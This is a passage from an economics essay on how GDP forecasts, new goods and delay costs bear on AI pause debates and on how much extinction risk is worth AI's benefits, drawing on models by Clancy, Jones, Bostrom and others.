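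I find this convincing for 2030 but much less so for a world where robots can do any job. Dragon needed people to sell it and make it work with other software, but such robots could do that work too. Trammell expects some country to allow this eventually, though he finds it plausible that regulation and slow adoption could hold growth down for two or three decades. Even at 30 percent annual growth, the economy would be about 700 times as large after 25 years, and we have no idea what people that rich would want to buy.

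Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, broke down the differences between experts' forecasts and found that beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy explained more of them than beliefs about how fast AI would progress. Even if experts agreed on AI's future abilities, much of their disagreement about growth would therefore remain.

### What a GDP forecast is good for

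A GDP forecast is still useful for many purposes, such as estimating roughly how much cheaper existing goods will become and how much governments can raise in taxes. In the extreme scenario, GDP grows at more than seven times its current pace, and NPR notes that the extra tax revenue could support workers who lose out. Trammell suggests that GDP growth may even be a fair guide to how fast the world will seem to be changing, if people notice goods roughly in proportion to what they spend on them.

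The usefulness of a GDP forecast for estimating welfare depends mainly on how far ahead it extends. Over the next few years, people will mostly buy the kinds of goods they buy now, so higher GDP should usually mean that they are better off, at least on average. A forecast for several decades ahead may be a very poor guide to welfare, because so much depends on which new goods people can buy by then.

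In Trammell's example, a buyer with $100 and ten goods to choose from has a utility of 9.00. If AI raised her spending by 32 percent, as much as GDP rises in the extreme scenario, but introduced no new goods, her utility would be 9.24. With two new goods and no increase in spending, it would be 10.56. A forecast of measured GDP would show the first outcome as 32 percent higher, even though she would much prefer the second. These utility figures depend on Trammell's assumption that old goods can raise her utility only up to a limit.

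## Estimating what a year of delay costs

GDP forecasts are also used in arguments about how fast AI should develop. If AI will make people richer, each year without it is a loss, and estimates of that loss usually start from GDP.

The economist Matt Clancy published an estimate of this kind, though for progress in general, in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (April 2026). He imagined that annual growth in US income per person rises from its usual 2 percent to 2.1 percent for one year, then returns to 2 percent. GDP per person is about $90,000, so the extra 0.1 percent is worth $90 to each of 340 million Americans, or $30.6 billion in total.

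The gain lasts beyond the year because later growth builds on a slightly higher base. The average American is about 40 and might work until 65, so Clancy counts 25 years of the extra income, which comes to $765 billion.

Faster progress should also improve health. American life expectancy has risen by about 0.1 years per year for several decades. Going from 2 to 2.1 percent is a 5 percent speed-up, and 5 percent more medical progress would add 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. The US health department values a year of life at between $282,000 and $1.5 million. Clancy uses the lower figure, which makes the 1.8 days worth $1,410 a person and $479 billion for the country. The income and health gains together come to about $1.2 trillion. With the higher figure, the health gain alone would be worth about $2.6 trillion.

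Clancy acknowledges that he simplified his estimate. He kept the gain at $90 a year, although it would grow with the economy, and he ignored people not yet born. Both choices make the total too low. He also gave a dollar in 25 years the same weight as a dollar today, which makes the total too high.

Clancy's *What is progress worth?* explains a fuller model. It compares a future with faster progress to one with ordinary progress plus cash payments, set each year so that people would be equally happy with either. The value of the faster progress is the amount someone would have to invest today, at market interest rates, to fund all the payments. Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), a public calculator based on this approach, follows both futures for 300 years. At Clancy's default settings, the model gives $1.2 trillion, the same as his simple sum, because the errors in that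 sum cancel out.

Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, used the result to argue against proposals to pause AI. He pointed to the value that would be lost over time, the people who would stay in absolute poverty, and the deaths from delayed medical advances. He allowed that some kind of pause might be worth considering in some circumstances, but thought that delaying a technology should require strong evidence.

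The welfare lost to a pause depends on how much AI would have added during the pause and how much of that people would make up afterwards. Clancy's figure is therefore not enough to estimate the loss.

### Late or never

Suppose AI would have raised US income by 1 percent this year, or $306 billion. If a pause delays that gain by a year and the economy then catches up fully, Americans lose $306 billion. If the economy never catches up, they lose that amount every year, or $7.65 trillion over 25 years. Whether the economy catches up affects the estimate more than any other assumption about the delay, and Clancy's estimate assumes that it never does.

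The lower figure is right only if AI produces a single gain. Suppose instead that AI would raise annual income by 1 percent of today's level this year, by another 1 percent next year, and so on for 25 years. A one-year pause would delay each of these gains by a year. Americans would then be $306 billion poorer in each of the 25 years than they would have been without the pause, and would lose $7.65 trillion in total, even though every gain eventually arrives.

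The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, has a formula that covers both cases. He draws a curve of how much value people's lives contain at each date. A delay moves the whole curve to the right, so people spend longer at today's level and, if the end date stays the same, miss some time at the final level. The loss is roughly

length of delay × (final level − today's level)

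whatever happens in between. With a single gain, the final level is 1 percent above today's, and a year's delay costs $306 billion. With 25 gains it is 25 percent above, and the delay costs $7.65 trillion. Ord applies the formula to the value of humanity's whole future, without discounting later years, but it works for any fixed period.

In a later essay, Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, explains why a lead of one year should last. He imagines all kinds of progress moving forward together. If only some fields advanced, the others might hold them back. (He also shows that the answer can reverse if faster progress brings humanity's end forward, but that is a question about catastrophic risk.)

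The same reasoning applies to a pause. The lower figure fits if a regulator spends a year reviewing one finished product while everything else continues, and the higher figure fits if the whole sequence of AI discoveries moves back a year. If AI companies stop training new models but research on chips, robots and medicine continues, AI might catch up quickly afterwards, and the loss would lie between the two figures.

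If rules permanently slowed AI progress by 10 percent, Americans would be only 0.1 percent poorer after the first year but 2.5 percent poorer after 25 years. The total loss would be about $9.9 trillion, more than the loss from stopping progress for a full year.

Some of the gap might also close by itself. Tom Davidson notes in *Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (2022) that researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first. He uses an estimate that each doubling of productivity makes new ideas about five times as hard to find. Extra research today therefore leaves harder ideas for later researchers, and the percentage gain in income fades toward zero. The loss from a delay should fade in the same way, because researchers would have easier ideas left to find. If productivity grows by 1 percent a year, about 2.4 percent of the remaining gap would close each year on this estimate, and the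 25-year loss would be about $5.8 trillion instead of $7.65 trillion. This may not hold for AI, which could speed up research itself, and Davidson says that bringing such a technology forward could be worth much more than ordinary research.

Davidson's model also helps with Krier's point about poverty, because a total in dollars understates how much losses hurt poor people. The model assumes that a 10 percent rise in income does the same amount of good whether a person is rich or poor. When everyone's income is 1 percent lower, someone who lives on $500 a year loses $5 and the average American loses $900. These losses are equally bad in the model, but the American's counts 180 times as much in a dollar total.

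### Delays that nobody can make up

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gives an extreme example of permanent loss. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so a civilization that reaches them late can never recover the energy they have already given off. Bostrom calculates that every second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay would lose only around a billionth of the total.

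Even a short delay can deprive people alive today of everything a technology offers, since someone who dies a month before a cure arrives never benefits from it. Bostrom concludes that people who care mainly about those already living have a stronger reason to want faster progress than people who care equally about everyone who might ever live.

The same distinction applies to Clancy's $479 billion estimate for health. The estimate assumes that everyone alive today benefits from slightly better medicine for the rest of their lives. If medicine caught up after a year, a few people would lose decades of life, but most would lose nothing because they would not have needed the new treatments that year.

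### New goods in the sum

New goods affect Clancy's total only through GDP and life expectancy. A new antibiotic would add to it mostly by extending lives, while a drug that made an illness more bearable without extending life would affect it only through GDP. In Trammell and Jones's example, string quartets lower GDP growth in the long run, so delaying their invention would eventually appear as a benefit in a sum based on GDP.

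The simplest correction for new-goods bias is to add the missing growth back. If true growth is 2.5 percent a year instead of 2 percent, a 5 percent speed-up is worth 0.125 percent of income instead of 0.1 percent:

| Growth missed by statistics, in points a year | Extra income from the speed-up | Income gain over 25 years | Total with health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | $765 billion | $1.24 trillion |
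| 0.5 | 0.125% | $956 billion | $1.44 trillion |
| 1.4 | 0.17% | $1,301 billion | $1.78 trillion |

The last row uses Nordhaus's high estimate, which includes both new goods and better versions of old ones. Even that estimate raises the total by only 43 percent, while the choice between "late" and "never" changes the cost of delay by a factor of 25.

The correction assumes that new goods will make up as large a share of AI's benefits as they did of past growth. If a pause mainly delayed cures for diseases that are now untreatable, the correction could be much too small.

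New goods matter far more in Trammell's model with a welfare ceiling. Take his buyer with $100, ten goods and a utility of 9. Suppose that her spending would grow by 2 percent a year and the product range by 1 percent, as in the illustration with interest rates. Now progress stops for a time and she stays where she is:

| Length of the stop | Extra spending she misses, as GDP would show it | Extra money for the ten old goods that would make up for the stop |
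|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $2 | $11 |
| 5 years | $10 | $104 |
| 10 years | $22 | no amount |

After one year, she needs a payment more than five times what GDP would show. After ten, no payment is enough, because even unlimited spending on ten goods could not make her as well off as she would have been. Clancy's fuller model would give no value in that case, because it values progress by the cash that would make up for its absence, and people can spend cash only on goods that exist.

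These results depend heavily on Trammell's formula and on the 1 percent growth in the product range, which nobody has measured. If the product range did not grow, the buyer would need exactly the $2 that GDP shows.

### Goods that never appear

In *New goods, old theory, and the welfare costs of trade restrictions* (1994), Paul Romer argued that a policy does far more damage when it stops goods from appearing than when it makes existing goods more expensive. His example is a developing country that taxes imported equipment. Foreign firms could sell the country many types of machine, such as front-end loaders, but each firm must first pay a fixed cost, for instance to set up a network for parts and repairs. This cost varies by type of machine, and a firm enters only if it expects enough profit to cover the cost.

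Suppose the government introduces a 10 percent tariff without warning, after the firms have set up. Every type of machine stays on sale, but local businesses buy 19 percent fewer of each. Output falls by 10 percent. Tariff revenue makes up for most of this, so national income falls by 1 percent.

If the firms know about the tariff in advance, they expect lower profits, and 19 percent of the types of machine never arrive. Businesses also buy 19 percent fewer of each remaining type, as before. Output falls to 0.81 × 0.9 = 73 percent of its old level, and national income falls by 19.81 percent, even after counting the tariff revenue. With a 25 percent tariff, national income falls by 6.25 percent if the range of machines stays the same and by about 47 percent if it shrinks.

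The losses differ so much because a business that faces a higher price gives up only the least valuable uses of a machine. If the machine never arrives, the business loses the most valuable uses too.

Romer stresses that this is an example, not a general proof. He chose numbers that make demand more sensitive to price than it probably is, which overstates the loss in both cases. He also ignored that many machines are more useful together, which could make the loss from missing types larger. Since the machines produce things for sale, GDP would reflect this loss, but it would leave out much of the loss from an absent consumer good.

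Romer's argument applies only partly to delay. His tariff keeps machines out for as long as it lasts, whereas a one-year pause delays their arrival by a year. Treating a short pause like a permanent tariff would therefore overstate the welfare lost to the pause.

The loss from a pause could become permanent if AI developers expect governments to impose another one whenever they get close to a breakthrough. They may then never start some projects, just as Romer's firms never set up their repair networks. Developers can plan around a pause that they know will end on a fixed date.

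A delay could also change which goods people invent, but this is a weak argument against delay because a different set of goods could be better or worse. Romer criticizes economists for treating the goods we have as the only ones we could have had. He calculates that the number of different programs that could fit on an old floppy disk has about a million digits. People will never write most of the useful ones, so which goods appear depends partly on chance.

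History suggests that many important inventions would still have come, only later, if their original inventors had failed. Ord notes that people developed agriculture independently in at least five parts of the world, so an early setback in one of them would probably not have prevented it. But he says the phonetic alphabet was invented only once. A delay to something like the alphabet could have lasted a very long time.

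### What continues during a pause

All these calculations assume that AI's benefits reach people as soon as the technology exists. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving very fast but to affect GDP with "long and variable lags". They think that growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable guess.

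Delay can still be costly when businesses are slow to adopt new abilities. If they always take ten years, an ability that arrives a year late comes into use a year late. In the example with yearly gains of 1 percent, the losses would start after ten years, and the 25-year total would be $4.6 trillion instead of $7.65 trillion. Delay costs much less if businesses are so far behind that they would not have used the newest models anyway, for example because they are still learning to use last year's.

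How much AI would add in a year is even less certain than how much of it people could make up later. With today's GDP, and 2 percent growth without AI, different forecasts imply these losses from a year's delay:

| Forecast | Income AI adds in one year | Loss if people catch up after a year | Loss over 25 years if they never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, average over ten years | 0.07% | $21 billion | $0.5 trillion |
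| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario for 2030 | under 0.5% | under $153 billion | under $3.8 trillion |
| Moll and Imas | 2 to 3% | $0.6 to 0.9 trillion | $15 to 23 trillion |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario for 2030 | 13% | $4.0 trillion | $99 trillion |

Acemoglu's forecast is close to Clancy's 0.1 percent. At the other extreme, Wachter infers from the scale of investment in AI that productivity will soon be about 2.7 times its current level. If output rose by as much, a one-year delay would cost about $52 trillion, more than 1.5 times annual US GDP.

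Delay therefore costs the most under the forecasts of people who expect the most from AI, including those who favor a pause. Semafor reported in July 2026 that the research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, wants the United States and China to agree on a temporary pause in frontier research. Its plan still includes enough AI progress for unprecedented economic growth.

A pause would probably not stop progress completely. Bayesian Investor's *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026) assumes that imperfect regulation would slow the growth of AI's abilities to a fifth of its normal speed. A one-year pause would then delay AI by 0.8 years, so the $7.65 trillion would fall to about $6.1 trillion.

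Existing models could also keep producing gains during a pause. Guthmann (*How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, 2026) imagines that companies stop training frontier models but can still fine-tune the ones they have, build better software around them, run them more cheaply and reorganize work to use them. He asks how much this would lower growth over one year, five years or longer, and says he has not seen a great analysis. If these improvements supplied half of AI's gains without a pause, the loss from pausing would be half as large as if they supplied none.

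During a pause, cheaper and better software would still help people use existing models for more of today's work, which GDP measures fairly well. These improvements might supply a much smaller share of the new goods. Some of the software might itself be a new good, but a treatment that only a more capable model could discover would have to wait. A pause could therefore have little effect on measured growth for several years while delaying the goods that patients would value most.

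## New goods and the risk worth taking for advanced AI

Estimates of the welfare lost by delaying advanced AI usually assume that AI is safe. But many people who favor a pause think advanced AI could kill everyone, and that more time for research would lower that risk. They have to ask how large a risk of extinction is worth taking for AI's benefits, and the answer depends heavily on whether those benefits include new goods.

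### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who can switch on an AI that makes everyone's consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of causing human extinction. He made up the risk figure as an illustration. The planner chooses how long to run the AI before switching it off for good.

Another year of AI adds 10 percent to consumption. It also brings a 1 percent chance of losing lives that are worth far more than what people consume. The planner should keep going until

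v = g / δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6 today. The ratio g/δ is 10, so the planner stops once people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the risk were 2 percent a year, the ratio would be 5, and the planner would never switch the AI on.

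How long v takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how fast extra money loses its value. With logarithmic utility it loses value slowly, so consumption must rise 55-fold. That takes 40 years of AI, over which the chance of extinction is one in three. With a curvature of 2, as in the examples from Trammell's model, a 57 percent rise in consumption is enough, and the planner stops after four and a half years, having taken a 4 percent risk of extinction.

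The results differ so much because a curvature above 1 puts a ceiling on welfare, like the one on Trammell's horses. Jones sets the utility of death at zero. If today's consumption is 1 and curvature is 2, the utility of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and never reaches 7 however large consumption c becomes. Americans today are therefore six sevenths of the way from death to the ceiling.

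In a richer model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Either everyone dies at once or AI's benefits last for good. The highest acceptable risk is then

1 − (value of the future without AI) / (value of the future with safe AI)

Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. Jones gives these limits:

| Curvature | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
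|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With exactly logarithmic utility, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for unlimited consumption. Jones finds this implication unappealing, and it is a good reason to take the lower rows more seriously.

The 7.1 percent depends on what happens without AI. An immediate rise from 6 to 7 would justify a 14 percent risk (one in seven) if people otherwise stayed at 6 forever. But ordinary growth would bring them closer to the ceiling of 7 anyway. At Jones's discount rate, that growth supplies half of the gain, so the acceptable risk is half as large.

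This ceiling does not apply to longer lives, because a second century of life can be as good as the first. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200 and raises the acceptable risk to more than a quarter at a curvature of 2 or 3.

### How much is left to gain

Jones's first model has no growth once the AI is off. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year and spreads the extinction risk over time. In one case, the best time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and in another, the planner no longer switches it on. The change matters less when AI gives 30 percent growth, because people become so rich that another 2 percent a year adds little.

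Houlden also lets the planner pause for six months to make the AI safer. If the pause cuts the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, it raises welfare only when extra money keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. The effects range from a loss of about 0.4 percent of the future's discounted value to a gain of 3.27 percent. Houlden's estimates of the best length for a pause contained a coding error. In August 2025 he reported that, with the code corrected, pauses are worthwhile in more cases.

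Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much more cautious conclusions. They suppose that AI raises growth from 1.75 percent to 30 percent a year, with a discount rate of 3 percent. With logarithmic utility, their planner accepts up to a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction. With a curvature of 2, the limit is about one in 100,000. They also calculate that if AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, humanity would have to survive for 42 years with logarithmic utility, or 379 years with a curvature of 2, for AI to be worthwhile.

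One in 100,000 is thousands of times lower than Jones's 7.1 percent, mostly because of how Growiec and Prettner scale utility. They set it to zero at a bare subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. With a curvature of 2, utility today is then within 0.002 percent of its maximum, so AI can add almost nothing. A year of life is also then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's calibration. Using 6 in Growiec and Prettner's model raises the acceptable risk to about 8 percent.

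Their case for spending on safety is more robust. With logarithmic utility, people in an economy growing by 30 percent a year would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. With Jones's scale, the figure is still about 80 percent.

### What new goods change

All these models have a single kind of consumption, and AI can only provide more of it. If AI also brings new goods, the ceiling on utility may rise.

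Suppose life today is worth 1 to someone, death is worth 0, and unlimited amounts of existing goods would raise the value of her life to 1.1. She should accept a risk of death of up to 9 percent (1 − 1/1.1) to get them. If AI also brings new goods that raise the value to 2.2, the limit rises to 55 percent (1 − 1/2.2). Trammell's buyer is in almost the same position. Her utility is 9, existing goods can raise it to at most 10, and ten new goods would double that ceiling to 20.

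But many of these goods might have come without AI. If ordinary progress would make her life worth 1.8, she gives up much more by gambling, and the limit falls to 18 percent.

| Value of life without AI | Value of life with safe AI | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 55% |
| 1.8 | 2.2 | 18% |

The 1.8 is roughly the value of the future if people get everything AI would have given them, but 20 years later, and the discount rate is 2 percent, as in Jones's model. If they had to wait 50 years, the acceptable risk would be about 35 percent. With a 20-year wait and a 0.5 percent discount rate, it would be only 5 percent. So new goods justify a large risk only if people would otherwise wait a long time for them, or never get them.

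Nobody has measured the 2.2 figure. On this scale, a life is 2.2 times as good as today's if a person would accept up to a 55 percent risk of death to have it. Someone can therefore use the arithmetic to check whether her judgments conflict, but not to find out how valuable the new goods would be.

### Quality against length of life

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive will otherwise die within decades. Launching it now, as opposed to never, raises people's quality-adjusted life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below

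1 − (q₀ m₁) / (q₁ m₀)

Here m₀ is a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence, and m₁ is the risk after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. When the yearly risk is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk, so someone expected to live 40 more years has an m₀ of 2.5 percent.

Bostrom's main case assumes that medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. He also considers a gain of only 20 years. The formula gives these limits:

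| Life expectancy after launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years (no change) | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

If AI adds 20 years to people's lives, new goods that double the quality of life also double the acceptable risk, but if it adds more than a thousand years, those goods hardly matter because the extra years alone justify almost any risk. But a therapy that stops aging would also be a new good, so the 97 percent acceptable risk depends almost entirely on one good that does not exist yet.

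The formula also assigns the same value to the thousandth year of life as to the next one. Bostrom doubts that most people value them equally, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying now. Health research suggests that the value of additional years diminishes mildly, with a curvature of about 0.26. Applying that curvature to the simple choice above would lower the acceptable risk from 97 percent to about 93 percent.

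What happens without AI matters more. If ordinary medicine were about to achieve the same death rate, m₀ and m₁ would be equal and the limit would depend only on quality, as 1 − q₀/q₁. A 10 percent increase in quality would justify a 9 percent risk, and 2.2 times the quality would justify a 55 percent risk, as in the earlier example.

### Why enormous gains barely change the timing

People may be able to launch superintelligence later, when it is safer. Suppose that a launch today has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. With a 3 percent discount rate and Bostrom's 1,400-year lifespan, his formula for the best launch date gives:

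| Quality of life after launch (today = 1) | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 2 | 6.7 years | 25% |
| 10 | 4.1 years | 32% |
| 1,000 | 3.6 years | 34% |

Doubling the quality of life after the launch shortens the wait by almost five years, but raising it from 10 times to 1,000 times the pre-launch level shortens the wait by only six months. Once life after the launch is good enough, the years before it matter little, so people should maximize their discounted chance of reaching that life.

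Waiting a year lowers the value of a successful launch by about 5.5 percent, because 2.5 percent of people die in the meantime and the rest discount the benefits by 3 percent. But when the risk of failure is 50 percent, a year of research raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, a relative increase of 10 percent, so waiting is worthwhile. When the risk is 34 percent, the chance rises from 66 to about 69 percent, a relative increase of only 5 percent, which is too little to make up for the delay. Making life after the launch a hundred times better doesn't change the best launch date, because it multiplies the gain and the loss from waiting by the same amount.

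Without discounting, even the first doubling of quality of life has little effect on the optimal wait, because 1,400 years of life is already so valuable. The optimal wait is 9.4 years if quality stays the same and 9.1 years if life becomes infinitely good.

New goods can therefore matter a great deal for whether to build superintelligence but much less for when. Someone who expects wonderful new goods has a strong reason to want AI eventually, but also to make sure people survive to enjoy them.

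Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a system they can test. In many of his cases, the best plan is to build that system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, partly because a pause could drive development to less careful countries or become permanent.

### Who decides and who counts

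The main complaint in Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they risk everyone's lives. He also doubts that people want what the calculation assumes. He expects that most would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030.

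That is a guess, since he cites no survey. If he is right, either people see little value in such a long life or they care about things besides their own survival, such as their children's future.

A defender of Bostrom can reply that a surgeon may calculate the odds of an operation without claiming a right to operate. That is a fair defense of the calculation, but the comparison also strengthens the concern about consent, because a patient can refuse surgery and nobody can opt out of an AI launch that might kill everyone.

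A second objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose a plan would certainly kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. The average is 42 years, compared with the 40 people have now, so the plan is an improvement if judged only by life expectancy, but most people would call it monstrous. A 97 percent chance of killing everyone gives the same average and seems even worse to anyone who cares about future generations, because the survivors of the first plan could still have descendants.

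One reply is that deliberately killing most people is morally different from taking a risk that everyone shares, and that the killing leaves the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives. Bostrom also uses the simple formula only as a starting point, but under his timing model, the best launch date can still carry a large risk. With a 50 percent initial risk, safety progress of 5 percent a year and no discounting, that date is about nine years away, when the risk is still 32 percent.

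The reply also does not remove the concern about descendants. Jones acknowledges a similar problem in his own model, where a 10 percent chance of extinction is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk.

Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, but counting them could change the answer substantially. In Jones's model, if AI does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls toward zero as the planner gives more weight to the distant future. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises instead, and the planner accepts a risk of about 91 percent even with a curvature of 3. This is partly because a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. But even with a fixed number of births, a planner who does not discount would accept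 a 50 percent risk to double everyone's lifespan.

These high figures assume that people would never learn to live longer without AI. If they would get the same treatments without AI a century later, a planner who cared equally about all generations would accept almost no risk, because a century of shorter lives is a small loss compared with losing the whole future.

### The case for gradual adoption

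Bostrom's simplified model has a single launch. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a technology that society can adopt sector by sector. It grows faster than the old technology, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back.

Society learns about the danger by waiting. Suppose people initially see a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous and that, if it is, disaster has a 10 percent chance of striking each year. After ten years without a disaster, they should lower their estimate to about 8 percent, and after twenty years to about 3 percent. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely.

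In the model, a technology that grows faster should eventually spread more slowly, partly because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Also, when output grows almost as fast as people discount it, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small share of them.

Private firms would adopt too quickly because they do not bear all the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that a government could ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

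Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for patience works best for goods that people can enjoy just as well later. The household in their model lives forever and consumes a single final good, so nobody dies while waiting for a treatment. In Bostrom's model, 2.5 percent of people die every year, which is a large part of the reason for launching sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn equally fast no matter how few sectors use the technology, whereas Bostrom expects the most useful safety research to begin once a finished system exists.

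Gradual adoption also offers little protection if the first sufficiently powerful system could kill everyone. When the dangers are less extreme, gradual adoption could let people have some new goods early while regulators hold back riskier uses. Medicine would be an obvious place to start, but Growiec and Prettner point out that the same AI might be able to design both vaccines and deadly pathogens. Regulators might therefore find it hard to allow the medical uses without also allowing the dangerous ones.

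## Valuing benefits that nobody can yet name

How much risk is worth taking for AI depends on how much its new goods would improve people's lives. Some of that improvement would come from goods that nobody could describe when the estimate was made. An economist can leave the benefits of these goods out, scale up her estimate by what past estimates missed, give the range of goods its own growth rate, or use a probability distribution that allows for very large surprises.

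To see how much this choice matters, suppose she has listed every good she expects AI to bring and estimates that in twenty years these goods will be worth $1 trillion a year to Americans, at today's prices. That is about 3 percent of today's US income of $30.6 trillion. The examples hold income at that level and assume for now that AI does no harm and that none of the goods would exist without it.

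### From $1 trillion to no limit

If the economist leaves out unforeseen benefits, she can call her $1 trillion estimate a lower bound. This is the easiest approach to defend because she doesn't have to invent a value for those benefits. But people who use the estimate may treat it as her best guess.

She could instead scale up her $1 trillion figure to reflect the growth that official statistics missed in the past. If measured growth was 2 percent a year and the statistics missed another 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points, as Nordhaus's estimates imply, true growth was 1.25 to 1.7 times measured growth. Her figure would then rise to between $1.25 trillion and $1.7 trillion.

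Bresnahan and Gordon's Sears catalogue experiment implies a multiplier of 1.35, rather than the 2 it seems to support. If the cost of living rose fivefold in a century instead of tenfold, living standards rose twice as much as the official figures show. But that gap built up over a hundred years, so it amounts to about 0.7 percentage points of missed growth a year.

A more basic problem is that these multipliers measure what statisticians failed to record, which can include goods that forecasters had foreseen. Video recorders were missing from the US price index until 1987, by which time they were familiar products. The economist needs to know what share of the value of new goods came from goods that forecasters had named in advance, which nobody has measured. Her total should be $2 trillion if the share was a half and $10 trillion if it was a tenth.

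Giving the product range its own growth rate requires a model. One option is Trammell's, in which old goods can raise well-being only up to a ceiling. His example buyer, who has $100 and ten goods, can stand for the whole country, with the named benefits treated as $3.27 of extra spending. If unforeseen goods also made the product range grow 0.5 percentage points a year faster for twenty years, she would have about 11.05 goods instead of 10 and a utility of 9.87. To be equally well off with only the ten old goods, she would need $751, or $651 more than she has now. Scaled up to the country, the extra $651 is $199 trillion a year.

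| Extra growth in the product range, in points a year | What people would pay for all of AI's goods | Payment that would make up for not having them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 0.1 | $5.1 trillion | $7.4 trillion |
| 0.25 | $9.2 trillion | $24 trillion |
| 0.5 | $13 trillion | $199 trillion |
| 1 | $17 trillion | no amount |

The middle column grows slowly because people can't pay more than their income, a limit that doesn't apply to the last column. In the model, every unforeseen good is also assumed to be as useful as an existing one, and nobody knows how much faster the product range would grow with AI.

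There is also no good reason to expect the range of important goods to grow steadily. Keynes (1930) observed in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that almost everything important that existed at the start of the modern age, such as the wheel, the plough and bricks, already existed at the dawn of history. If he was right, the range hardly grew for thousands of years and then grew very fast.

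The last option is to use a probability distribution. Suppose the economist sees an even chance that unforeseen goods will be worth more than $1 trillion a year and a 1 in 10 chance that they will be worth more than $10 trillion. A lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve for the logarithm of the value, can match both judgments. Its mean is $5 trillion. Adding the $1 trillion from named goods brings AI's total benefits to $6 trillion on average, with a median of $2 trillion. If she instead sees a 1 in 10 chance that unforeseen goods will be worth more than $100 trillion, the average total rises to about $640 trillion.

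A Pareto distribution, in which extreme values are more likely, can match her original two judgments equally well, but its mean is infinite. If she caps unforeseen benefits at $30 trillion, roughly all of US income, the mean total falls to $4.8 trillion. The mean therefore depends mostly on outcomes for which she has no evidence. The median is more stable, but it does not reflect how large the surprises could be.

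| Treatment | Main assumption | AI's benefits per year |
|---|---|---|
| Leave unforeseen goods out | Every named good arrives | at least $1 trillion |
| Scale up by past omissions | Statistics missed 0.5 to 1.4 points of growth a year | $1.25 to 1.7 trillion |
| Let the product range grow | AI adds 0.1 to 0.5 points a year for 20 years | $5.1 to 199 trillion |
| Use a long-tailed distribution | Unforeseen goods have a 1 in 2 chance of exceeding $1 trillion and a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding $10 trillion | median $2 trillion, mean from $6 trillion to infinite |

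Even without the infinite answers, the highest figure is about 200 times the lowest.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Past forecasts offer some evidence about how many goods people can name in advance. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) had a panel grade these predictions in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*

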